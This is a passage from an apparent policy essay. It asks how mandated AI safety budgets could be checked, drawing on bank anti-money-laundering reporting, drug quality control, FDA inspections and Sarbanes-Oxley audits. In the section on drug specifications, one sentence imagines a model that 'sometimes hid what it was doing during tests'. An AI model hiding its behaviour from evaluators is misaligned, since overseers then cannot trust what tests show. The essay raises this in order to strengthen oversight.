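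The American figures roughly fit. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything. But these national totals cover less than a decade, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001.

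Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections, using official records on the number and quality of their reports. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities followed up, and the increase wasn't confined to low-quality ones. Pressure from an inspector who reads the files may work differently from the threat of a large fine. Real reports also have room for detail, which helps investigators distinguish a strong suspicion from a formality better than the government in the model can.

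The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing, and financial businesses of all kinds filed about 4.6 million in the government's 2023 financial year. Takáts cites an official estimate of half an hour to three hours per report, which means that filling in the forms alone would take 2 to 14 million hours. American regulators have started to reduce the pressure to report. In October 2025 they told banks they needn't record their reasons for not filing a report, and that a transaction close to $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require one. This makes it less burdensome not to report, which in the model has much the same effect as charging a fee for reporting.

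TD reported far too little, unlike the bank in the model, which reported too much. TD was fined for each day it lacked a working programme, regardless of how many reports it had missed. That kind of fine gives a bank no reason to file useless reports, and neither does a spending floor. If a floor ensured that banks examined their transactions, the government could keep the fine for a missed report moderate.

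AI labs could have the same problem. If the fine for failing to report a safety incident under California's law became very large, a lab might spend much of its safety budget writing up every odd output, and its auditors would rightly count the cost as safety spending. This would be another case of means-ends decoupling.

### Did powerful risk officers protect banks in 2008?

In the 2008 financial crisis, some banks lost far more than others on risky mortgages and the securities built from them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether the standing of a bank's risk staff had anything to do with it. They collected information by hand on 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and gave each one a yearly score from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts:

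- whether the company had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole business
- whether that officer was an executive officer of the company
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

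By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, but these officers differed in rank. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases.

Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how much their shares lost on the worst 5% of trading days. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a related finding that fewer borrowers defaulted at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay.

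A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and promote its risk officer, in which case the officer isn't the reason for the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli take this objection seriously, and one of their own results supports it. In the years after the 1998 Russian financial crisis, banks that had suffered badly in it had weaker risk functions than other banks and didn't strengthen them any faster, which suggests that some banks were reckless and stayed that way.

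Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire strong risk managers to handle them, which would make the managers look less effective than they are.

Some banks may have a lasting culture of caution or recklessness, so Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's tail risk tended to be lower in years after its score had risen. But a scare might have led a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To check this, they ran one test that allowed for the bank's earlier risk and another that used changes in the scores of similar banks to predict changes in its own. The link held in both. They conclude that changing attitudes to risk can't explain all of it, but they also say that the effect of these attitudes is very hard to separate from the effect of stronger risk management.

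That seems about right, though changes at similar banks are an imperfect guide. Whatever prompted them, such as a warning from regulators, could also have directly made the bank being studied more careful. A more basic limit for anyone designing a safety budget is that the score leaves out how much a bank spent on risk management and how many people worked on it. The score is therefore evidence that rank matters, but it can't show whether rank matters more than money.

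### When the law required a risk officer

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to the chief executive and the committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used these requirements to test how risk committees and chief risk officers affect a bank's risk when the law mandates them.

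They studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, and compared those that the law forced to change with those that already complied when it passed. Other parts of the Act should have affected both groups, so a difference between them would suggest that the committee or the officer had an effect. They also compared banks just above a threshold with banks just below it. They found no detectable effect from the risk committees, and weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer raised risk. Banks generally became less risky after the law passed, but the new committees and officers don't seem to have been the reason.

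The test is cleaner than Ellul and Yerramilli's because these banks didn't choose the change, but it is also rather small. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later reported that there were too few banks near $50 billion to run the threshold comparison for chief risk officers. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, still found no evidence that either requirement had an effect, though a sample this small could have missed a modest benefit.

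Other studies that Balasubramanyan and colleagues review also cast doubt on the value of formal risk roles. Hines and Peters found that the risk committees financial companies set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, perhaps because having one made everyone else feel entitled to take chances. But Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

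The two main studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly measured whether there was one. A bank can meet a legal requirement to have a risk officer by giving the title to someone the traders ignore. The law tried to prevent this by specifying whom the officer reports to, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public filings whether banks had followed that part.

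### Risk staff without power at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had many employees whose job was to detect problems. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million because employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened many accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over this in five years, but it had continued.

The bank's independent directors published their own investigation in April 2017. They put much of the blame on a decentralised structure in which head office deferred to the people who ran each business. The retail division had its own risk officer, who answered mainly to the division's head, who was also responsible for the sales targets. The chief risk officer at headquarters could ask questions and press for changes but had limited authority over the division. Lawyers, personnel staff and auditors tended to handle each incident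 separately and so missed the pattern.

The directors had some reason to favour an explanation that put most of the fault below the board. But the reporting lines are documented, and a larger budget at headquarters probably would not have changed the sales targets. The bank later moved its risk staff out of the businesses and under central control.

### What a safety chief would need besides money

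No study here varies the budget while holding authority constant, or the reverse, and TD was short of both. This evidence is too weak to rank them, but the cases do suggest an order in which they fail. Too little money kept TD's staff from seeing most of what was going on in their bank, while Wells Fargo's staff could see a good deal but lacked the authority to stop it.

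## Quality and safety functions in drug companies

Quality staff in a drug factory can stop the company from selling a batch of tablets, even if the sales department objects. Wells Fargo's risk staff had no such power. The law doesn't say how much a drug company must spend on quality staff, but the company can't sell a batch that nobody has tested, so it pays for the testing. Forged records have defeated this arrangement in some well-known cases. American regulators also use supervised compliance programmes for companies that settle fraud charges, and restrict who may receive the most dangerous medicines.

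### The right to reject a batch

American drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit. The federal rule *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, published online in the eCFR, gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records for errors and approves specifications, which are the limits a product must meet, such as how much active ingredient a tablet may contain. The only resource the rule requires for the unit is "adequate laboratory facilities".

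The duty to test gives that wording a more definite meaning than the EU code's "appropriate" resources for AI safety. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 batches a year, and each takes 40 hours of testing and record-checking. The unit needs 40,000 hours, or about 25 people. If the company pays for only 20, about 200 batches will still be in the warehouse at the end of the year. If a batch sells for $300,000, the company is holding up $60 million of sales to save five salaries. When production doubles, so does the testing, and the budget has to increase to cover it. TD Bank's managers didn't face this pressure, because an overdue alert didn't stop a customer's money from moving.

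European law requires a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), to certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the QP must ensure that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in line with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidance. Nobody can watch every step, so the QP may delegate many of the checks and rely on the company's quality systems, but still needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded" (quoted in *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*). A chief executive who wants to release a doubtful batch therefore has to find a QP willing to risk their career by certifying it.

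The American rule doesn't say how senior the head of the unit must be or whom that person answers to, and the evidence on banks' risk officers suggests this is a gap. Some companies don't put the unit's authority to reject batches in writing. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding about one company whose procedures left it out. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream and approved its manufacturing and quality records.

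### False records at Ranbaxy

A veto is only as reliable as the test results it is based on. Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, sold generic copies of branded medicines in the United States. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, an executive who compiled data for the company's American applications, spent about three months investigating its products. He allegedly found rampant falsification at two factories, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*. The false data covered what the drugs contained, how long they lasted in storage, and whether the body absorbed them as it did the branded versions.

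The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later barred imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs. In 2011 the company agreed to ensure that its data were accurate and to accept extra third-party oversight, according to Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013). Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts in May 2013. The counts included making false statements to the government and failing to report drugs that didn't meet their specifications, according to Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013). The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013), a notice from the health department's inspector general.

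The pressure that makes managers fund a quality unit also gives them a reason to fake its work. Forging a result costs almost nothing and lets the company release the batch the same day, whereas an honest test takes time and may lead the company to discard the batch. A spending floor would have helped at Ranbaxy only if staff forged results because they had too few people or machines. If managers wanted to sell drugs that would have failed testing, they could have altered a bigger laboratory's results too.

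### Inspectors who arrive without notice

FDA investigators almost always arrive unannounced at American drug factories. At foreign factories, the agency has generally given notice, sometimes as much as twelve weeks, according to *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. FDA investigators there have also relied on translators provided by the factories.

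As a result, Eban (2019) reports, companies in India arranged FDA investigators' travel and took them golfing and to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, and executives at different companies shared the information in a WhatsApp group. Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in 2013, persuaded the agency to try inspections with little or no notice. A colleague booked the travel through the US embassy because staff in the India office had been leaking the plans.

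The first unannounced visit, in January 2014, was to a Ranbaxy plant. The FDA had planned it for a Monday, but the organiser feared a leak and moved it to Sunday morning. Two investigators found dozens of workers preparing for the next day by backdating training, cleaning and laboratory records, and a notebook listing the documents they needed to forge. This was eight months after the guilty plea and more than two years after the company had accepted outside oversight. The visit offers an unusually clean comparison, because the same investigators would probably have found complete records there a day later. Another plant had perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that didn't exist.

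Eban reports that the rate of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60% under the programme. She gives no counts, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 16% or from 25% to 40%. Investigators may also have started with the plants they trusted least. The FDA ended the programme in summer 2015. Eban points to political pressure to approve more cheap medicines. According to GAO, the FDA's own reasons were that the programme had lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and that officials needed to analyse the data.

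The FDA began a second pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and extended it to China in July 2023. By May 2024, it had made 94 of 114 pilot inspections in India without notice, and 16 of 28 in China, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). Congress had meanwhile ordered the agency to evaluate how announced and unannounced inspections differ, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World, but the FDA doesn't seem to have published a result. The case for unannounced inspections still rests mostly on what investigators happened to see.

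The pilots covered only a small part of the inspection work. Companies had notice of 90% of foreign inspections in the 2023 financial year, according to Global Key Solutions' *GKS Researchers Publish Study on FDA's Foreign Drug Inspection Gap*. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits abroad. By August 2026 it had reported that 87% of its India office's inspections so far in 2026 were unannounced, up from 47% in the 2025 financial year.

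That rise looks smaller in absolute numbers. In 2025, about 65 of the office's 139 inspections (47%) were surprise visits. So far in 2026, about 66 of 76 (87%) have been. The number of surprise visits has barely changed, although the 2026 count covers only part of the year. Most of the increase in the share came from a fall in announced visits, from about 74 to 10. A lab can likewise raise its safety percentage by cutting the other spending that counts toward the total.

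Fewer inspections may themselves do some harm. Duke University economist Emily Cuddy led a study of FDA inspections from 2012 to 2022. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, the study found that factories complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection.

Inspectors' findings also have less effect when the regulator fears the consequences of acting on them. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang, 2025) reports that over a dozen years the FDA gave exemptions to at least 22 foreign factories that had violated critical standards. Inspectors described a "cascade of failure" at one factory in 2022. The agency barred the factory from the American market, then exempted more than 20 of its drugs. According to Gies Business (2025), GAO found a link in 2016 between bad inspection results and drug shortages. A regulator therefore has some reason to fear that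 strict enforcement will leave patients without medicines. If hospitals and government offices came to depend on a lab's model, the lab's regulator would have a similar reason to hesitate.

### Agreements after a fraud settlement

A company that defrauds America's public health programmes can lose the right to sell to them. That would ruin a large drug company, and patients would lose its medicines. The health department's inspector general therefore often agrees not to exclude a company if it signs a corporate integrity agreement, which usually lasts five years.

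The company must appoint a compliance officer who isn't subordinate to its chief lawyer or finance chief. It must also train its staff, give them a way to report wrongdoing, and hire an independent review organisation, often an accounting or consulting firm, to check things like its payments to doctors. Many agreements also require a yearly board resolution in which the directors state that they have looked into the compliance programme and believe it is effective, or explain why they can't.

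The agreements don't set a budget, but they impose enough duties that complying very cheaply is difficult. They set penalties in advance, typically $1,000 to $2,500 for each day that the company neglects a duty. At the higher rate, a year without a compliance officer would cost about $900,000, a trivial sum for a large drug company. Exclusion is the serious threat, but the inspector general has the same reasons not to carry it out as it had for signing the agreement.

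Pfizer signed integrity agreements as part of settlements in 2002, 2004, 2009 and 2018. The $2.3 billion settlement in 2009 covered the illegal promotion of several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra. Pfizer had promoted Bextra illegally until 2005, so some of the offence took place while the company was already under an agreement. According to Pain News Network's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued*, the drug company Cephalon paid a $425 million fine in 2008 over off-label marketing, which is promoting a drug for uses the regulator hasn't approved. Cephalon also signed an integrity agreement.

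Cases like these can't show whether the agreements work, because a simple count of repeat settlements could make a useful agreement look worthless. Only companies the authorities have caught sign these agreements, and those companies may well break the law more often than others anyway. Reviewers and hotlines also make new offences easier to find. And prosecutors take years over a case, so a company may settle during an agreement over something it did long before.

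A better study would date each offence by when it happened and compare companies that signed agreements with companies that settled similar charges without one. That comparison could still be biased, because the inspector general probably demands agreements from the companies it trusts least. Pfizer's record still shows that these requirements can't be relied on to stop illegal selling while they are in force.

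### Fentanyl for the wrong patients

Cephalon's settlement covered several drugs, including Actiq, a lozenge containing the opioid fentanyl. Actiq is one of a group of fast-acting fentanyl products absorbed through the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already take opioids around the clock. In someone whose body isn't used to opioids, any dose can slow breathing enough to kill.

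The FDA can require a manufacturer to run a programme to control a medicine's risks. In May 2023, 63 drugs or classes of drugs had such a programme, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. The fentanyl programme, which began in March 2012, required doctors and pharmacists to take training and enrol, patients to sign a form, and distributors to supply only enrolled pharmacies.

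Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme for *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. The programme was doing well by its own measures. After five years, it had enrolled 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients. The manufacturers, who ran it jointly, had agreed with the FDA that 65% correct answers in a survey would show adequate understanding. At the end of the first year, 86% of pharmacists, 87% of prescribers and 91% of patients knew that people without opioid tolerance shouldn't take the drugs.

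In the insurance claims data from the fourth-year report, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had no record of the required week of opioid treatment just before their fentanyl prescription. A year later, the figure ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

The surveys were weak evidence even of what pharmacists and prescribers knew. Over the five years, only about 4% of the pharmacists and 6% of the prescribers the manufacturers contacted took part before each survey closed at around 300 answers. But even a perfect survey of doctors' knowledge would not have established whether they followed the rules.

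Two changes made such doctors harder to spot. The form doctors signed originally included the sentence "My patient is opioid tolerant". Manufacturers and some doctors complained that the programme's conditions restricted clinical judgement, and the FDA replaced the sentence with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant, so doctors no longer had to state that the patient was opioid tolerant. The survey changed in a similar way. In the second year, 39% of prescribers said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, an unapproved use, and in the fourth year 34% still did. The fifth survey asked what the label allowed instead of what doctors prescribed, and only 18% answered incorrectly.

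The manufacturers also had to find doctors who broke the rules, and could suspend them. After five years, they had reported no prescriptions to patients without tolerance and no removals of doctors, which isn't very surprising, since those doctors were their customers. The FDA asked for better tracking in 2014, for claims data in 2015 and for more detailed claims data in 2016. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives".

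Most of this is means-ends decoupling. The manufacturers enrolled people, trained them and ran the surveys, as the programme required. An auditor who checked those tasks would have found them done, but they had too little effect on who received the drug. The unused power to suspend doctors is closer to policy-practice decoupling, since the manufacturers had a plan for suspensions and didn't carry it out.

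The programme did some good, though. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined 99,601 fentanyl prescriptions paid for between 2010 and 2014 by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by 22.5% when the programme started, which would take it to about 23%, and then kept falling by about 2% a month. Total prescribing fell by 27%, but within about a year it began climbing back towards its old level.

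These shares are lower than Rollman and colleagues' partly because the two studies define tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods, from one week to 90 days before the first prescription. In the FDA documents, patients counted as tolerant only if they had been treated for the full week immediately beforehand. The FDA doubted that method and asked the manufacturers to validate it, so 51% may be too high. Even under the looser definition, many patients received a drug that could have killed them.

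Prescribing recovered as Subsys, a new spray, became the most popular product in the group. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its manufacturer, Insys, helped doctors and patients with the programme's requirements, which suggests that the company treated the safety paperwork as part of selling the drug. A jury later convicted Insys's founder of racketeering conspiracy in a case about bribing doctors to prescribe Subsys.

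The FDA began tightening the programme in March 2019, soon after Rollman and colleagues' study came out (Brennan, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*, 2019). Under the version it approved in December 2020, doctors had to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription, pharmacies had to check whether it had changed, and outpatients had to join a registry. These rules might have shown whether checking each patient works better than testing what doctors know. But the manufacturers announced they would stop production at the end of September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs (FDA, *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*, 2024). A critic quoted by Pain News Network blames the extra paperwork for driving doctors away, though the site also mentions high prices and the cost of opioid lawsuits. If the critic is right, the stricter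 rules reduced unsafe use partly by making the drugs impractical for the cancer patients who needed them.

A lab could easily use a mandated safety budget to repeat the first version of this programme. It could train every engineer in its safety policy, report that 90% had passed a test and charge the cost to the safety budget. The equivalent of the insurance claims would be a record of how many models the lab had released with serious unresolved problems.

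### A specification to fail

Quality staff can reject a batch because the standard for an acceptable one was written in advance. If a tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose and the sample contains 91%, the head of sales has little basis for objecting. An AI lab's safety team often has no such limit. It may report that a new model sometimes hid what it was doing during tests, and an executive may reply, perhaps correctly, that the last model did the same or that the tests were unrealistic.

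A regulator could set specifications for parts of a model release. It could require a filter to block a given share of a fixed set of dangerous requests, or require the lab to finish a list of tests before launch. A model that passed might still be dangerous, but the regulator could show that a lab hadn't finished a test as easily as it can show that a drug factory hadn't tested a batch. The requirement would also push the lab to fund testing, as the factory's duty does, because a lab with too few testers would launch late. The safety team would need a say over the list, as the American quality unit has over specifications. Otherwise, executives could save time by shortening it.

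Even with a good specification, rejecting a model would be harder than rejecting a batch. A factory that throws away ten of its 1,000 batches loses 1% of its output, and its quality staff get used to rejecting them. A lab that releases four major models a year would lose a quarter of its releases by rejecting one, and its safety chief might make that decision only once or twice in a career.

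## What audits of internal controls have shown since 2002

A regulator that sets a minimum for safety spending will get its figures from the labs, and somebody has to check them. Publicly traded American companies have faced outside checks of this kind since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate and to catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that the person who orders chips can't also approve the payment.

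### Two reports on the same controls

Under Section 404, management assesses the company's financial controls every year and publishes its conclusion. At larger companies, an outside auditor then tests the controls and publishes a signed opinion on whether they work, called an attestation. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) lists three groups of companies that can skip the attestation: those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands; those with less than $700 million of such shares and less than $100 million in yearly revenue; and, for at most five years, newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion.

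Both reports depend on the idea of a material weakness. Moss Adams' *Understanding and Remediating Material Weaknesses in Public Companies* (2025) gives the official definition as a flaw or combination of flaws in a company's controls that leaves "a reasonable possibility" that the company won't prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. A company with even one material weakness can't call its controls effective, although its accounts may still be correct. If the example lab let any engineer relabel a finished job as safety work without leaving a record, the controls over its safety figures would have a material weakness even if nobody had ever relabeled a job.

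The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that regulates auditors and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board issued its first standard for control audits in 2004 and replaced it with a risk-based one in 2007. Auditors now concentrate on the accounts where a material error is most likely, and they no longer have to perform some procedures the board considered unnecessary. The auditor of a safety budget could do the same, checking the interpretability team's jobs briefly and examining training from human feedback much more closely, because safety and product work mix there.

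The new standard didn't resolve the main complaint about Section 404, its cost to small companies. *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that small companies still paid proportionately more for the audit than large ones did.

### What the audits cost and what they catch

When Section 404 took effect, American companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of that threshold. Foreign companies below $700 million could delay only the auditor's attestation, which helps separate the effect of the attestation from that of management's own report. Iliev found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market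 value of small companies.

That result applies to small companies in the early years, when the audits cost more. In a more recent GAO sample of 96 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from attestation, and generally levelled off a year later. The sample is too small to represent all American companies, but the increase is tiny for a frontier lab. If the example lab paid a hundred times as much for an audit of its safety budget, the bill would be about $22 million, or 0.2% of its R&D spending. The cost argument that has dominated the Section 404 debate therefore has very little force here.

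Exempting companies has costs too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective, and so left problems unrepaired, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. The misreporting also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value, because investors didn't know about the weak controls.

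The last figure shouldn't simply be added to the other cost, because when investors overpaid for shares during the delay, the sellers gained. Even without that figure, the estimated losses are almost twice the savings. These losses fell on shareholders of a minority of the companies, while shareholders of all of them benefited from the lower fees, which may explain why the exemption is popular.

Ge and colleagues couldn't observe misreporting directly, so they estimated which companies were doing it. Their sample included 5,302 companies exempt from auditor attestation, according to freewritings.law (2018), a legal blog. About 9.3% of those that called their controls effective had ineffective ones, and attestation would have lowered that to 5.8%. On these figures, attestation would prevent a little over a third of the false reports, which is worthwhile, but a regulator who trusted every attested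 report would still be wrong fairly often.

Other comparisons give different results for how much the auditor adds. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) covers companies that had claimed effective controls and later had to publish corrected accounts, known as restatements. The restatement rate was 46% higher where only management had reported on the controls. However, the companies without an auditor's report were mostly smaller and may have made more mistakes anyway.

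*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* makes a closer comparison, among companies worth less than $150 million. Some had to start assessing their own controls but didn't need an auditor's attestation. Their likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more than that of similar-sized companies that did need one. Self-assessment alone apparently did some good, perhaps because a finance chief who has to sign a statement about the controls checks them. A lab might likewise find errors in its safety figures the first time it had to publish them, even before an audit.

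The Act's overall effect is harder to establish. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, concludes that the quality of financial reporting seems to have risen after the Act, but finds only weak evidence that the Act caused the rise.

### Most of the warnings never came

Investors should hear about weak controls before they hear that the accounts are wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, measured how often this happened among companies that had restated their accounts and whose controls had demonstrably been weak when the errors occurred. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts. Most of the companies and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective, and the proportion disclosing a weakness fell over time.

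This is the strongest sign of ceremonial compliance in the research on Section 404. The companies had filed the reports and paid the auditors, but most of their investors got no warning.

Incentives seem to have influenced which companies disclosed weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside funding, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of accounting problems, or had recently changed their auditor or managers. Greater effort by the auditor also made disclosure more likely.

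Auditors may miss fewer than two-thirds of material weaknesses, because a sample of companies that restated their accounts leaves out most of those that repaired their controls after an auditor found a problem. In an invented example, 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and auditors find it at 800 of them. Most of those 800 repair their controls, so only 5%, or 40 companies, later restate. The other 200 don't know they have a problem, and 42%, or 84, restate. Only 32% of the 124 companies that restated had disclosed a weakness, although auditors had caught 80% of the weaknesses. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

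However, this doesn't easily explain why companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were less likely to disclose. An AI safety auditor that also sold tests, training or advice to the lab it audited would have the same conflict of interest.

The decline in reported weaknesses is also ambiguous. Journal of Accountancy found that 15.7% of companies reported a material weakness in the first year of Section 404 and 10.3% in the second. Companies may have repaired their controls, as the Act intended, or learned to describe the same problems as less serious. Rice and Weber's results suggest that such relabeling explains at least part of the decline. A regulator who saw labs report fewer problems with their safety figures each year would have to work out whether the labs had fixed the problems or relabeled them.

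### What happened to companies that gave a warning

Companies may have failed to report weak controls partly because nobody punished them for it. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported a material weakness and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted to one when they restated.

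Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that companies that had given no warning were more likely to face penalties. Companies that had given one generally did worse, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. They were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to face class action lawsuits, and 15% to 26% more likely to lose a chief executive or finance chief. They were also somewhat more likely to change auditors. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. The pattern held even where there was evidence that a company had misstated its accounts on purpose.

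Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it, which gives the SEC and shareholders' lawyers a better case.

Companies may also have given warnings because their problems were worse in ways the study couldn't measure. The sample leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate, and those companies may have benefited greatly from disclosing. But a lawyer advising a company on whether to disclose still has to consider what happens if the repair fails, and the study's results suggest that a company in that position is better off if it kept quiet.

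An AI lab would face the same choice. Suppose the example lab reports in March that its job labels are unreliable, and in October corrects its safety share from 25% to 19%. The March report proves that its executives knew about the problem. A competitor that made the same correction without an earlier warning could call it an honest mistake. A spending rule that punished only the final shortfall would therefore discourage early warnings. To avoid this, the rule could also punish false statements that the controls worked, or reduce the fine for a lab that had reported the problem first.

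### What made auditors work harder

The company being audited pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to look too closely. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that better control audits tend to mean higher fees and more adverse opinions, in which the auditor declares the controls ineffective. Both make it more likely that the client will dismiss the auditor. (Researchers have tested one remedy, changing who picks and pays the auditor, on factories in India.)

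Under the Act, PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of each large firm's audits and report how many fell short. DeFond and Lennox (2017) compared changes in a firm's inspection results with later changes in its opinions, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year. When inspectors found fault with more of a firm's control audits, the firm began to give more adverse opinions.

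Frightened auditors could produce the same result by failing every client, much as banks in Takáts' model report every transaction when fines are too high. DeFond and Lennox checked for this in a 2015 working paper and found that the extra adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work. These findings are better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and they suggest auditors had been missing weaknesses they could have found.

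Some governments, including China's, long refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies that list their shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors who were open to inspection with those who weren't. The inspectable auditors reported more material weaknesses and gave more warnings that a client might not survive, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference, but the finding agrees with DeFond and Lennox's.

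Audit firms inspect their own audits. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that staff could often predict which audits their firm would choose, and that they put more work into those audits. After a good rating they returned to their earlier level of effort, and after a bad one they worked harder on the client's later audits. The extra work improved the client's accounts only if the PCAOB considered the firm's internal inspections adequate.

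KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done poorly in PCAOB inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, some of its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. One source was a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. Staff then reviewed and revised the papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

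The inspected audits would have looked better than the rest of KPMG's work, and the PCAOB could have concluded that its inspections were succeeding. Dean and Larsen's plan for AI labs has a similar weak point, because the company draws the sample of projects it describes. It would be safer for the auditor to draw the sample, after the lab can no longer edit the logs.

### Audit committees that ask questions

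The Act also makes an audit committee of the company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, setting the auditor's pay and receiving complaints about the accounts. In principle, this means the executives whose figures are being audited can't dismiss an auditor who challenges them.

Beasley and colleagues (2009) interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies. Many took the work seriously and said they avoided joining committees that existed only for show. But the interviews also revealed practices that looked ceremonial, and the same committee could be thorough in one part of its job and perfunctory in another. Directors have good reason to describe their own work favourably, so ceremonial practices are probably more common than the interviews suggest.

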